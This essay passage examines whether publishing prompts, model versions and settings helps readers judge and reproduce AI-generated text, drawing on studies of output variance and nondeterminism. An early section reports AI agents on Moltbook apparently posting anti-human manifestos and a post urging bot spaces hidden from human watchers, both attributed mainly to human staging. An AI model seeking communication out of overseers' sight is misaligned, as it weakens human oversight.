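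When nobody publishes prompts, researchers have to look for indirect traces of them. In early 2026 journalists reported that AI agents, programs that use a model to act on their own, were discussing their consciousness and founding religions on a social platform called Moltbook. Li (2026), a management scholar at Tsinghua University, examined 91,792 posts to see how much of this came from people. The software behind the agents, OpenClaw, has a regular "heartbeat", so an agent that nobody interferes with posts at fairly even intervals. When a person prompts it, the rhythm breaks. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation,

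CV = σ/μ,

where μ is the average time between an agent's posts and σ is the standard deviation of those times. An agent that posts every four hours exactly has a CV of 0. One that waits one hour, one hour and then ten hours has the same average but a CV of about 1.06.

None of the viral phenomena began with an agent whose timing was clearly autonomous. Li also had a natural experiment when the agents' owners had to restore access by hand. Afterwards, the themes that people had started became between 2.48 and 7.22 times less common, which suggests that they had depended on human effort. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li concludes that the consciousness claims and the manifestos against humanity were likely human performances staged through AI. Uneven timing shows that a person probably stepped in, but not what the person typed. Someone may have dictated a manifesto word for word or only suggested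 a topic, and Fortune (2026) quoted a description of a kind of post in which a human guided the subject and AI did the writing. A published prompt would let readers distinguish these cases.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy shared screenshots of a famous post that called for private spaces where bots could talk without humans watching. Business Today (2026) reported that *MIT Technology Review* later found the post was written by a person pretending to be a bot, so it had no prompt.

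### Human writers' hidden briefs

Human authors also hide their briefs and motives, and readers tolerate this. Editors commission opinion pieces with a conclusion already in mind, and ghostwriters produce speeches to order. A commenter under Boudry's note made a similar point, that most people who use AI as a ghostwriter would once have used a person, who could also make mistakes and embarrass them. It seems odd to demand the prompt when nobody demands the email in which a minister told an aide what to put in a speech.

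Part of the answer is that readers know more about human writers than they can learn from a single text. They may know a columnist's politics, past errors and habits of citation. An aide can object to instructions and may refuse to write something false. Grok produced both remorseful and defiant statements in the same thread, and a press officer who did that would lose credibility. When a columnist publishes generated text without disclosing it, readers still rely on what they know about her, such as that she reads the studies she cites, though that may not be true of this text.

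Groys's comparison is also relevant here. It would be pointless to demand to see a human author's intention, since most of it is never written down, but a prompt already is. And when the stakes are high enough, people do ask about human motives, as when they want to know who paid for a study or a political advertisement.

The objection is stronger when a writer has checked every sentence of a generated essay, believes all of it and can defend it. That writer may have started with a one-sided prompt, but another essayist may have started with a grudge, and it is hard to see why only one of them should have to disclose the starting point. Sometimes a statement of interest would also tell readers what they need to know from the prompt. If the newsletter had signed its paragraph "Campaign for a Town Center Charge", readers would have assumed, without seeing the prompt, that the paragraph left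 out the failures.

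## The view that a text should be judged by what it says

The third view is that a writer who publishes a text has already given readers what they need to judge it. If the argument is good and the facts are right, it makes no difference whether a person, a model or both produced the words. The political commentator Richard Hanania and the economist Tyler Cowen come close to this view.

### What Hanania and Cowen hold

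Hanania imagines people admiring the work of a brilliant young thinker and then discovering that a machine generated every word. As Boudry quotes him, "It shouldn't really matter", and people should hope for more of the same work. Hanania allows a possible exception for memoirs, which are personal by nature. In *Let Bad Writers Use AI to Compose Text* (2026), he finds nothing inherently wrong with letting AI compose text, but he considers it unethical to keep quiet about it, because people ought to disclose whatever publishers or readers might find relevant.

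The two positions are compatible. A shop should tell a customer who asks where a shirt was made, even if the country makes no difference to the shirt. Hanania has disclosed more than his own rule requires. In *Can AI Replace Me Already?*, he tested whether a model could match his style and showed readers the prompts, in which he told it what opinions to hold and what comparisons to make. He pointed out that the prompts let readers see how much of the work was still his.

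Hanania's duty to disclose depends on what readers care about, and Cowen predicts that they will stop caring, in a *Free Press* article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *You will learn to love AI writing* (2026). He gives the example of Paul Simon's "American Tune", which borrows a melody from Bach, who had taken it from a love song that Hans Leo Hassler wrote in 1601. Few listeners know this, and hardly any mind. Cowen expects that people will someday feel the same way about text written with AI's help, and that they often won't know which texts those are. His prediction could come true even if readers ought to care.

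The song is a good comparison for texts that people read for pleasure. A melody can't be false, so listeners lose little by not knowing where it came from. But Boudry mentions that Cowen himself has been impressed by an author's learning and then found out that there was no author, so what he had concluded about a person from the text was wrong.

There isn't much evidence yet for the forecast. Boudry noticed that nobody commenting on the article about the Islamization of France seemed to realize that AI had written it, but readers who don't notice may still object when they find out. A moderator of the EA Forum (2026), the effective altruism movement's discussion site, was surprised by how many poll respondents didn't mind reading generated text. Another moderator thought some of them had answered as if AI already wrote as well as people do.

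### Arguments for ignoring the source

In logic, an argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Neither condition depends on who wrote the argument. Even the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who wants journals to reject AI-written submissions, accepts this in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026). But readers can usually check from the text only whether the conclusion follows, not whether the premises are true. Suppose someone argues that shops always recover within two years of a driving charge, so the shops in a town that introduces one this spring will have recovered two years from now. The conclusion follows, but a reader can't tell from the sentence whether the premise is true.

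People who see no need to disclose who wrote a text usually cite ghostwriting, which readers already tolerate in speeches. A commenter on the EA Forum pointed out that busy senior researchers often talk an idea through with a junior colleague who then writes the article, and saw no reason to treat an AI ghostwriter differently. Boudry's own example of AI ghostwriting gone wrong partly supports this view. The rector of his university had ChatGPT write her inaugural address and delivered it with three invented quotations out of four. A careless human speechwriter could have made the same mistake, and anyone could catch it by looking up the quotations, without seeing the prompt.

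But people accept ghostwriting mostly where they expect it. Everyone knows that ministers have speechwriters. A student who hires someone to write an essay is cheating, because the teacher expects the student's own work. Another EA Forum commenter expected the same of posts there and thought that using a research assistant's words would be dishonest unless the author said so. The precedent of ghostwriting therefore can't settle what writers should disclose unless we know what readers expect from that kind of text.

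The Philosophers' Magazine's *Against AI Exceptionalism* denies any sharp line between assisted and unassisted writing. It traces the value people put on individual authorship to a Romantic ideal, in which a text matters as an expression of one person's inner life. That ideal suits some lyric poetry better than a legal brief, a textbook or a business memo. The magazine's editor, Daniel Kodsi, has compared drafting with AI to using a dictionary, an editor or a style guide, according to Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs*, which disputes his view. Few people read a textbook for the author's inner life, but they do want whoever chose the facts to know the subject. Drafting with AI differs from using a dictionary in this respect, because an AI can choose the facts.

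One EA Forum commenter compared disclosure to food packaging, arguing that readers should be able to see that AI wrote most of a post before they decide to read it, just as shoppers can see all the ingredients. Someone replied that food needs an ingredient list because people can't otherwise tell what is in it, whereas they can see every word of a text and warn each other about bad ones. People do judge texts this way. A commenter on Hanania's *all writers will end up ai maxxing* complained that Hanania had become long-winded and repetitive. The commenter blamed AI, perhaps wrongly, but didn't need to know the cause to notice the repetition.

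The comparison with food is stronger than the reply suggests. Diners can taste whether a soup is too salty, but someone with a nut allergy needs the ingredient list. Similarly, readers can see that a post repeats itself but not whether its author opened the studies it cites. Working out what a text says also takes time. The moderator who introduced the forum's policy had seen many posts that looked worth reading but, on closer analysis, contained only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas.

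The same reply also raised the objection that compulsory disclosure is a form of thought policing. On this view, people may think with whatever tools they like, provided they take responsibility for the words they share. If they publish garbage, they don't have to label it, but others will stop listening to them. The columnist Megan McArdle's experience in March 2026 helps explain the worry. She wrote on X that she used AI to find reading material, transcribe interviews and raise objections to her own arguments. Hanania reports that critics told her to find a new job, and that one philosophy professor said a healthier media culture would at the very least have got her fired. These critics objected to how she prepared her columns rather than to anything in them.

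A disclosure rule can also change how people work without banning anything. The EA Forum at first asked authors to put a notice at the top of their posts, though it has since switched to automatic labels. A commenter pointed out that the notice looked like a warning, so some people might work in a worse way to avoid it. The policy's author replied that making AI drafting slightly less attractive had been part of the purpose, but thought posts would rarely get worse as a result. Another commenter complained that the rule applied to the wrong people. They said someone could repeat a model's faulty research in their own words and have nothing to declare, while someone who had checked everything and redrafted many times with the model would need a notice.

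These are good reasons not to treat a label as a measure of quality. The proposed remedy, that people stop listening to bad writers, is weaker. It works against someone who posts regularly under one name, but not against someone who posts once or keeps changing names. Even when it works, the first readers have already wasted their time.

### Proofs that a computer can check

The case for judging a text by its content is clearest in mathematics. In July 2026 a commenter on the *Daily Nous* post asked whether a solution to the Riemann hypothesis would still be worth reading if an AI had found it. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a function closely connected to the prime numbers equals zero. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that in November Levent Alpöge got Anthropic's models to prove a generalized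 version of it, in 17.4 million lines of Lean.

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Each step has to follow, by fixed rules, from axioms or from results already proved, and a program goes through the steps one by one. Let C mean that the proof passes this check, T that the theorem is true, and A anything readers might learn about the author, the model or the prompt. Leaving aside possible bugs in the checker,

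P(T | C, A) = P(T | C) = 1.

Once readers know that the proof passes the check, its origin doesn't affect how likely the theorem is to be true. A mathematician who distrusts Anthropic can rerun the check.

Nobody could have checked this proof by reading it. Its 17.4 million lines would take 201 days to read at one line per second without a break. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, which would take 21 hours at the same speed.

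People still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem in English. The Computational Complexity blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes a slight mismatch. OpenAI had disproved the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, needs exponential time. The written paper gives a limit on the running time of a new algorithm, and the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker limit. Someone who relies only on the computer's check can therefore claim only the weaker limit. The blogger hadn't verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that the conjecture was "toast". Aaronson, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), considers Lean-certified proofs well beyond the standard journals normally demand.

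A correct proof can still be badly written. *An AI-discovered smooth random fast dynamo on T³* (2026), a mathematics paper, describes how its author got the proof idea from ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra and asked the model to turn it into a paper. The result made a simple idea hard to understand, so the author rewrote the argument from scratch instead of checking the generated version. The paper also includes the original prompt, adapted from one in an earlier preprint. Readers don't need the prompt to assess the finished proof, but other mathematicians can adapt it.

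### Credit for a proof

Readers who can check whether a result is true without knowing its source may still want to know whom to credit. Hulick (2026), in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, describes an AI result that is correct but challenges mathematicians' norms for crediting ideas.

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of houses. In November 2026, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, presented a way to find one in linear time, which means in time proportional to the size of the network. An earlier algorithm had achieved this by using random choices, and another that didn't use them was very slightly slower than linear. The gap had been open for decades, and Aaronson's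 wife, Dana, had spent about two years working on it.

The three authors wrote that AI had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They named the model, 6.2 Astra, and said they ran it at a mixture of the Ultra and Max effort levels. They themselves verified the work carefully, then simplified and clarified it. None of this affects whether the algorithm works. Other computer scientists can check the proof just as they would if the authors had thought of everything themselves. But without the disclosure, readers would credit three people with an idea that their colleagues had failed to find for decades, and a university might well hire or promote them for it.

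*Online Transportation via Shifted Geometric Scales* (2026), another algorithms paper, credits AI in more detail. Its authors filled in a checklist on which AI counted as contributing to a task, such as finding the approach or developing the proof, only if it did as much as a human co-author would. They answered "no" for asking the research question and "yes" for everything else, including the writing. They also specifically credited ChatGPT with the idea of having the algorithm minimize a second quantity together with the first. Readers who admire that step know it came from ChatGPT, which they couldn't tell from the label "AI-assisted" alone.

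Disclosing the model matters even more if two groups used the same one. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that a doctoral student at MIT and two University of California cryptographers used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in different ways on one problem. Mathematicians usually treat two separate solutions as independent discoveries. If both groups got the decisive idea from the model, the discoveries are less independent than they look, and a reader couldn't tell this by comparing the proofs.

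### What it costs to check an article

Most texts don't come with a program that checks them. Take an article that a person can read in ten minutes and that contains 40 factual claims. Assume that each claim takes three minutes to check, which is optimistic for anything in a printed book. Checking them all takes

40 × 3 = 120 minutes,

or twelve times as long as reading the article. If a thousand readers each did this, they would spend 2,000 hours. If the writer checks everything once and readers can rely on that, the cost is two hours. Readers therefore depend heavily on who vouches for an article, even when every claim in it is open to inspection.

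Generated text makes this worse, because the writer may have spent very little time on it, as Boudry did with the quicker of his two AI-written replies. In a comment on the *Daily Nous* post, the philosopher Patrick Lin thinks it reasonable to skip anything written with AI. He argues that people already have too much to read and that an opponent using a model can produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them.

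Spot checks are cheaper. If m of the 40 claims are false and a reader checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false claim is

1 − C(40 − m, k) / C(40, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose four claims are false. A reader who checks five, which takes 15 minutes, will find at least one of the four 43 percent of the time. If only one claim is false, the chance drops to 12.5 percent, and the whole argument may depend on that claim. Spot checks are better at exposing a sloppy article than a mostly careful one with a serious mistake.

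Readers can also share the work. Forty people could check forty claims in three minutes by taking one each, but they would have to coordinate. If each person picked a claim at random, each claim would have a (39/40)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.36 chance of being missed, so about 15 would go unchecked. A reader could instead ask another model to check the article, which might take only a few minutes for published facts and figures. The reader would then be relying on that model rather than on the writer.

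Schwitzgebel bases his case against AI-written philosophy on this shortage of time. A good argument is good whoever makes it, but readers have to decide what to read and how much of it to verify. He thinks it helps them to know that an expert wrote the text, because this is evidence about the quality of the evidence. For a claim that the reader hasn't checked, there is usually a difference between

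P(true | text, author) and P(true | text),

whereas for a machine-checked proof there is none.

Other philosophers replied that readers can get this evidence elsewhere. Dale Miller argued that publication in the journal *Ethics* is such strong evidence of a paper's quality that it no longer matters much whether a human wrote it. Another commenter found that papers vary widely in quality even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic more deeply than any referee. Both could be right, since a referee's approval might be enough to persuade someone to read a paper but not to accept its conclusion.

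Schwitzgebel also assumes that human experts think better than models, which some commenters doubted. The recent proofs strengthen their case, at least in mathematics. But if models became more reliable than experts, the source of a text would still be evidence, and it would count in favor of text written by a model. The EA Forum policy's author suggests that readers may eventually prefer to know that an AI has checked a post before they read it. Better models might therefore make readers more interested in a text's source, contrary to Cowen's forecast.

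### Where the source matters less, and where it matters more

Of everyday texts, instructions that readers can safely try are the most like proofs, because readers can check them without asking who wrote them. For example, a reader can test a spreadsheet formula for adding up a column on three numbers. Testing works less well when mistakes are slow to appear or dangerous, as in a guide to edible mushrooms.

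Fiction can also do without a known author, because readers can decide for themselves whether they like a story. One EA Forum user wrote a complete draft of a story, had Claude redraft it, and combined the best parts of both. He linked to the original draft so readers could tell him if they preferred it. He finds models more helpful with fiction than with other writing, and least helpful when he needs to convey exactly how sure he is.

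That degree of certainty is much of what people want from an expert. A doctor who writes that a lump is "almost certainly" harmless has chosen not to write "probably". Schwitzgebel thinks that experts' choice of words reflects things they may not know they are responding to. When they read a model's draft, they can easily accept a word that is only approximately right. If he is right, a sentence is better evidence when the doctor wrote it than when the doctor only approved it, but the patient can't tell from the text which the doctor did.

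Eyewitness reports and accounts of personal experience are even harder to judge by what they say, because readers often have nothing to look up. Hanania's possible exception for memoirs should cover these too, including restaurant reviews and the anecdotes in political essays. A witness can use a model to improve the wording, but only someone who was there can confirm what happened.

A reader of Boudry's newsletter described one such case, an essay that gave Jewish readers arguments against people who deny that Jews are a people. The essay described a dinner where someone had to argue the point all evening. Many commenters asked whether the dinner had really happened, not realizing that AI had written the account. A real dinner would have shown that a person had managed to answer like that under pressure. Boudry's reader thought the account was fake and complained that it gave people who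 might face such an evening unrealistic expectations of how anyone would behave.

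## Whether the prompt and settings can reproduce the text

If the newsletter that printed the paragraph about a driving charge had also published its prompt, model version and settings, a reader who ran the prompt again with the same model and settings would almost certainly get a different paragraph. How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to reproduce.

The strictest standard, same words, requires the rerun to match the published text token for token. A looser one, same claims, requires the rerun to state the same facts and reach the same conclusion, in any wording. A third, same spread, applies to many runs taken together and requires each kind of output to appear about as often for the reader as it did for the writer. If 30 of the writer's 100 runs advised against the charge, about 30 of the reader's 100 should too.

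The spread of outputs can be reproducible even when single runs often disagree. If a model recommends the charge in half its runs, no matter who runs the prompt, then readers who run it many times will get about the same spread, but two readers who each run it once have an even chance of getting opposite advice.

A reader who suspects that the writer has published a false prompt would want to see it produce the same words. Someone about to vote on the charge cares more about the claims than the exact wording. Anyone who treats Grok's apology as evidence about Grok needs to see how the output varies over repeated runs, because a single output may be a fluke.

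### Sampling and the same words

At each step the model gives every possible next token a score. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, software turns the scores into probabilities with

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

The sum runs over all the tokens, so each probability is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). Suppose the text so far is "The shops lost" and only three tokens can come next.

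| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| little | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| some | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| much | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

Two runs would pick the same token 51 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 77 percent of the time at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "little" approaches 1.

Small chances of disagreement add up over a long text. The surprise of a token, measured in bits, is −log₂ p, so "little" carries about 0.6 bits at temperature 1 and "much" about 3.5. Assume that the tokens of an essay carry 0.5 bits each on average, which makes most of them quite predictable. Probabilities multiply and surprises add, so an essay of 1,000 tokens carries 500 bits, and the chance that a new run will produce exactly that essay is

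2⁻⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumption. With a tenth of the surprise per token, the chance of getting the same text would still be only about one in a quadrillion. Very short texts are much more likely to repeat. A ten-token answer, at 0.5 bits per token, would come out the same about once in 32 runs.

A record could in principle get around this by including the seed, the starting number from which computers usually derive their random choices. The same seed leads to the same choices if the probabilities are also the same. In practice, a company's servers don't compute exactly the same probabilities every time, so a prompt and a seed may not be enough to reproduce the text. Many people expect them to be enough because, in the information argument for publishing prompts, the seed would fix the random choices R and the model is a fixed procedure f.

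### Why the words can change at temperature zero

The same prompt often gives different words at temperature zero, even though there are no random choices at that setting and so no seed should be needed. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI lab Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why.

The explanation starts with rounding, which can make a total depend on the order in which numbers are added. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 1,230, 4 and 4 from left to right, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, loses the second 4 in the same way, and gets 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. Thinking Machines added eight numbers whose true total is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

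A server can add the same numbers in a different order each time, even though the calculations that produce a model's text usually contain no additions whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. When Thinking Machines ran one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, every result was identical to the last digit. This is evidence against the popular explanation that graphics chips do many additions at once and use the results in whatever order they arrive. Willison wrote, in a post with the same title as the analysis, that he had believed this explanation too.

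Servers process requests from different users in batches to make full use of the chip, and the size of these batches does vary. In a large batch, each of the chip's cores can compute whole sums. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits long sums among several cores and then combines the partial totals. This changes the order of addition, and therefore the rounding. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a writer's text can depend very slightly on how many other people are using the same model at that moment.

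These rounding differences matter only when two tokens have almost the same score. But once one token differs, everything after it may differ too, because the model is continuing from a different text.

Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, a model that anyone can download, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and the other 8 with "New York City".

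These counts put a limit on how often two readers would get the same words. If qₖ is the share of runs that produced text k, the chance that two runs match is

Σₖ qₖ² ≤ max qₖ = 0.078,

or less than 8 percent. The claims did better, at least at the first fork. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of the birthplace are right.

Thinking Machines then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 texts came out identical, but generation was slower. On one chip with a smaller model, 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after some improvement. A company with millions of users has good reason to avoid a 60 percent slowdown that benefits only the few who want identical reruns. The method also works only within one setup, because another type of chip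 or version of the software may round differently, so a record meant to let others reproduce the exact text would have to name both.

### What writers can still set

Many of the leading closed models, which run only on servers their owners choose, don't accept a temperature of zero. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, this restriction still applies to the newest models. For an earlier Fable model, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* requires the temperature to be 1.0 or unset and top P to be at least 0.99 or unset. A writer who uses that model therefore gets text sampled from nearly the full range of probabilities and can't narrow that range.

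OpenAI makes an exception for models that can run with the reasoning effort set to "none". A writer can therefore still lower the temperature on GPT-6.1 Terra by turning off its reasoning, but GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't have that option. Outside the American companies, the documentation for Kimi, a family of Chinese models, also lists both settings as unchangeable for one of its models.

Effort is a much vaguer setting than temperature. Claude Fable 5.2 has five effort levels, but at each level the model determines when to think and for how long. Two runs at "high" can therefore involve different amounts of reasoning before the first word of the text. Because the reasoning also consists of tokens, it gives the runs many more places to diverge. A reader also can't apply an effort level to another company's model, since "high" has no common definition.

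A setting that a writer reports may have had no effect. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, accepts a temperature for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 but ignores it without giving an error. Someone who set the temperature to zero for either model through OpenRouter might well report "temperature 0" in good faith, even though the model had sampled as usual. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter also ignored one of its two effort controls on Claude 4.6 and newer models.

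### Inputs that a reader can't supply

Even a reader with the right model and settings may not be able to give the model the same input, because companies publish only part of the system prompt and some chat applications add facts from a user's earlier conversations to later ones. A writer and a reader who enter the same prompt about a driving charge may get different answers if the application has stored that the writer owns a shop and that the reader cycles to work. Hobart wants this personalization when he asks for an essay suited to his interests, but it prevents a reader from reproducing the writer's version.

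Stored instruction files cause the same problem, and the writer may have forgotten about them. OpenAI suggests telling GPT-6 Astra to name the file and quote the instruction whenever a stored instruction makes it pause or depart from what the user wanted. This would help the writer discover some of the stored instructions that affected the text.

Readers also cannot reuse some of the model's reasoning. In a long conversation, Claude Fable 5.2 can use its reasoning from earlier turns, which the software stores in "thinking blocks". According to Anthropic, these blocks work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it. If a reader copies the writer's entire exchange, including the blocks, and continues it from an unlinked account, the system removes the reasoning before the model receives the request. The request still succeeds, so the reader may not notice the removal.

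The model that generates a text may not be the one the writer requested. Fable 5.2's safety filters decline some requests, and developers can have those requests retried automatically on Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. If a retry produced the text, a record listing only the requested model would name the wrong one.

Finally, companies retire models. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 on April 1, 2027, less than 17 months after the date in its name. Models behind chat aliases can be retired sooner. OpenAI set July 23, 2026, as the end date for "gpt-5.1-chat-latest". After a shutdown, readers can send the prompt only to a successor, which may respond differently to the same words. For example, asking Claude Fable 5.1 to answer without thinking usually works, but in Anthropic's tests, the same request didn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

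A company can also change a model without changing its name. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the default version is "gpt-6-astra", with no date. A writer who records that name has been as exact as OpenAI allows, but a reader a year later can't tell from the name whether the model has changed.

### Reruns that search the web

The web pages a model finds can change a great deal even within a day. For *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026), Pykälä and Kaski sent Google's Deep Research the same question about cybersecurity ten times on April 27, 2026. The system searches the web and writes a report with citations. These reports were typically about 5,300 words long.

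They compared each pair of reports with a measure called Jaccard similarity. For two sets A and B it is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of items that the sets share divided by the number of different items in both together. Identical sets score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0. For the web addresses that the reports cited, the median was just over 0.01. A typical report cited 79 addresses, so two typical reports would share only one or two of them. For the companies, products, hacker groups and other named things in the reports, the median was 0.12, which for reports of typical length means that they shared about 35 names out of 162.

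The reports agreed most on governments and hacker groups, which have relatively few well-known examples, and hardly at all on security products and techniques. These differences don't show that the reports contradicted each other, since two pages can support the same claim and such a broad question lets the system choose what to write about. Pykälä and Kaski tested only one system with one prompt, and they couldn't separate the effect of finding different pages from that of summarizing the same pages differently. But *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, describes markedly different reports from repeated prompts on Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's research tools.

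For a text with a bibliography, a list of the sources the model opened is more useful than the ability to rerun the prompt. A reader who reruns it will probably get a different bibliography and learn little about the one the writer relied on.

### How often the claims change

Requiring a rerun to reproduce every claim in a text is a strict test. If an article has 40 factual claims and each has an independent 95 percent chance of appearing in a rerun, 38 will recur on average, but all 40 will recur in only about 13 percent of reruns (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13). It is more useful to check whether each claim recurs, starting with the conclusion.

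Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, measured how often an AI agent's conclusion changes when the prompt and data stay the same. Liu gave each agent 40 data sets, three times each. Each data set contained 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight other series of numbers that might help to predict them. The agent could analyze the data however it liked, and then had to conclude whether its forecasts would beat the historical average.

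| Model | Chance that two runs reach different conclusions |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | about 47% |

The last figure follows from Liu's results for agreement among all three runs. Qwen3-32B gave three matching conclusions for 45 percent of the data sets that contained no real pattern and 15 percent of those that did, or 30 percent overall. In the other 70 percent, two of the three possible pairs of yes-or-no answers disagree, so the chance that any two runs disagree is 2/3 × 0.70 ≈ 0.47, compared with 0.5 for two coin tosses.

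These were deliberately difficult cases, where the pattern was weak or absent. Models are steadier on easier questions. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), which used exam questions with fixed answers, no model's score varied by more than 1.6 percentage points over five runs. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a security company, covers repeated searches for flaws in computer code. When models found a flaw that the company's own tool had also found, they usually found it in all five runs (134 of 158 cases). Of the 161 other problems they reported, 80 appeared only once. Well-supported claims in a generated essay would probably also recur more often than marginal ones, although code is only a rough guide to prose.

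Much of the disagreement comes from a few choices that the prompt leaves open. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), Gao and Xiao had 150 agents test six hypotheses about trading in a large American investment fund, all with the same data. On whether trading volume had grown, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Nearly all of that range came from whether the agents measured volume in dollars or in shares. Among agents that used the same measure, that range was at most 0.25 points. The two Claude models in the experiment also consistently preferred different measures, so a reader who used the wrong model might get a different answer for that reason alone.

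In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six models analyze public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. They ran each combination of model, prompt and temperature ten times, for 480 attempts in total. Identical settings gave different estimates, and a few led to different conclusions even at temperature zero. Most runs, however, found no statistically significant relationship between the number of appointments and the rate of reappointment. Where the estimates differed, the models had often made different choices about sorting the records or handling missing values, which the instructions didn't specify.

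Writers who want readers to be able to reproduce their claims should therefore settle such choices in the prompt or list the ones the model made. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tried the first approach with a well-known study of whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. They gave AI analysts one human research team's documented method and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The new estimates clustered around the team's original one. With less guidance, the AI analysts often reached opposite conclusions from the same data, though part of that variation came from using four models and five styles of instruction.

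For the newsletter, the equivalent choice might be how to define "little" lost trade. Asking the model whether sales fell by more than 5 percent within a year should give more consistent answers than asking whether shops suffered.

### Exact wording

A paraphrase of the prompt isn't good enough, because a small change in wording can change the output. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had to select genes from a table of results. With an identical prompt, each model returned the same genes every time. After a small change to the wording, Claude's selection stayed the same and ChatGPT's changed somewhat, but the overlap between Gemini's two selections fell to 0.15, on a scale where 1 means that one selection contains the other.

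Liu found that adding a single sentence to the prompt had a large effect. When the prompt added that earlier research indicated a real pattern, Claude Opus 5.5 concluded that its forecasts would succeed in 61 percent of cases, compared with 32 percent when the prompt added that success was very unlikely. For GPT-6.1 Terra, the figures were 87 and 34 percent. Summarizing either prompt as "I asked the model to look for patterns in the data" would be accurate but would omit the sentence that mattered most.

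Bertran and colleagues conclude that researchers should disclose exact prompts as they would code and data. Their argument requires only that the prompt affects the conclusion, which both experiments support, and not that it reproduces anything word for word.

A claim that recurs in every run can still be false. A model that learned a wrong date in training may repeat it a hundred times. In 44 percent of the simulated data sets that Liu knew contained no pattern, Terra reported that its forecasts would beat the average. A rerun tests whether the model would repeat a claim, but readers need other evidence to find out whether the claim is true.

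### Reproducing the spread

The best standard for reproducing sampled text is getting the same spread of outputs. Rounding differences hardly affect the spread, since they change each probability by a tiny amount. Checking it requires the exact prompt, the same model and many runs, but not the seed.

A single rerun reveals very little about the spread. If a model writes a striking draft one time in ten, a reader who runs the prompt once has a 90 percent chance of getting something duller than the published text, even if the writer has been completely honest. With more runs the estimate improves. If a model reaches some conclusion with probability p, the share of n runs that reach it will typically differ from p by about

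√(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.5 and 100 runs, the standard error is 5 percentage points. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, generating a hundred 1,000-token essays costs $4, plus the cost of any reasoning tokens. A reader could afford this for an important essay, but a person or another model would then have to sort the hundred results.

Liu's study includes a small test of whether the spread recurs. Because OpenAI offered Sol and Terra only under undated names, Liu later ran both again with the original prompt and data. In the data sets without a pattern, Sol reported success in 16 percent of cases the first time and 20 percent the second, while Terra went from 44 to 41 percent. These rates are close, even though a single conclusion from either model had a 15 or 20 percent chance of changing. But in the data sets with the strongest pattern, Terra's rate fell from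 84 to 71 percent, somewhat more than chance would usually produce in 80 cases. OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime, but outsiders cannot find out because the name is undated.

The spread of answers across runs is also the best check on a writer who ran a prompt many times and kept the answer he liked. If the published essay concludes that the charge would help the town, but 90 of a reader's 100 runs conclude the opposite, the essay was at best an unusual draft. The reader can learn this without reproducing the writer's exact words.

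### What a record can achieve in each setup

Writers have the most control with an open-weight model, whose learned numbers, or weights, anyone can download and run. No company can retire a reader's saved copy or put a hidden system prompt in front of it. The writer can also choose the temperature, the seed and software that runs deterministically. If the model doesn't search the web, a reader with the same weights, chip and software can get the same words, though generation is slower.

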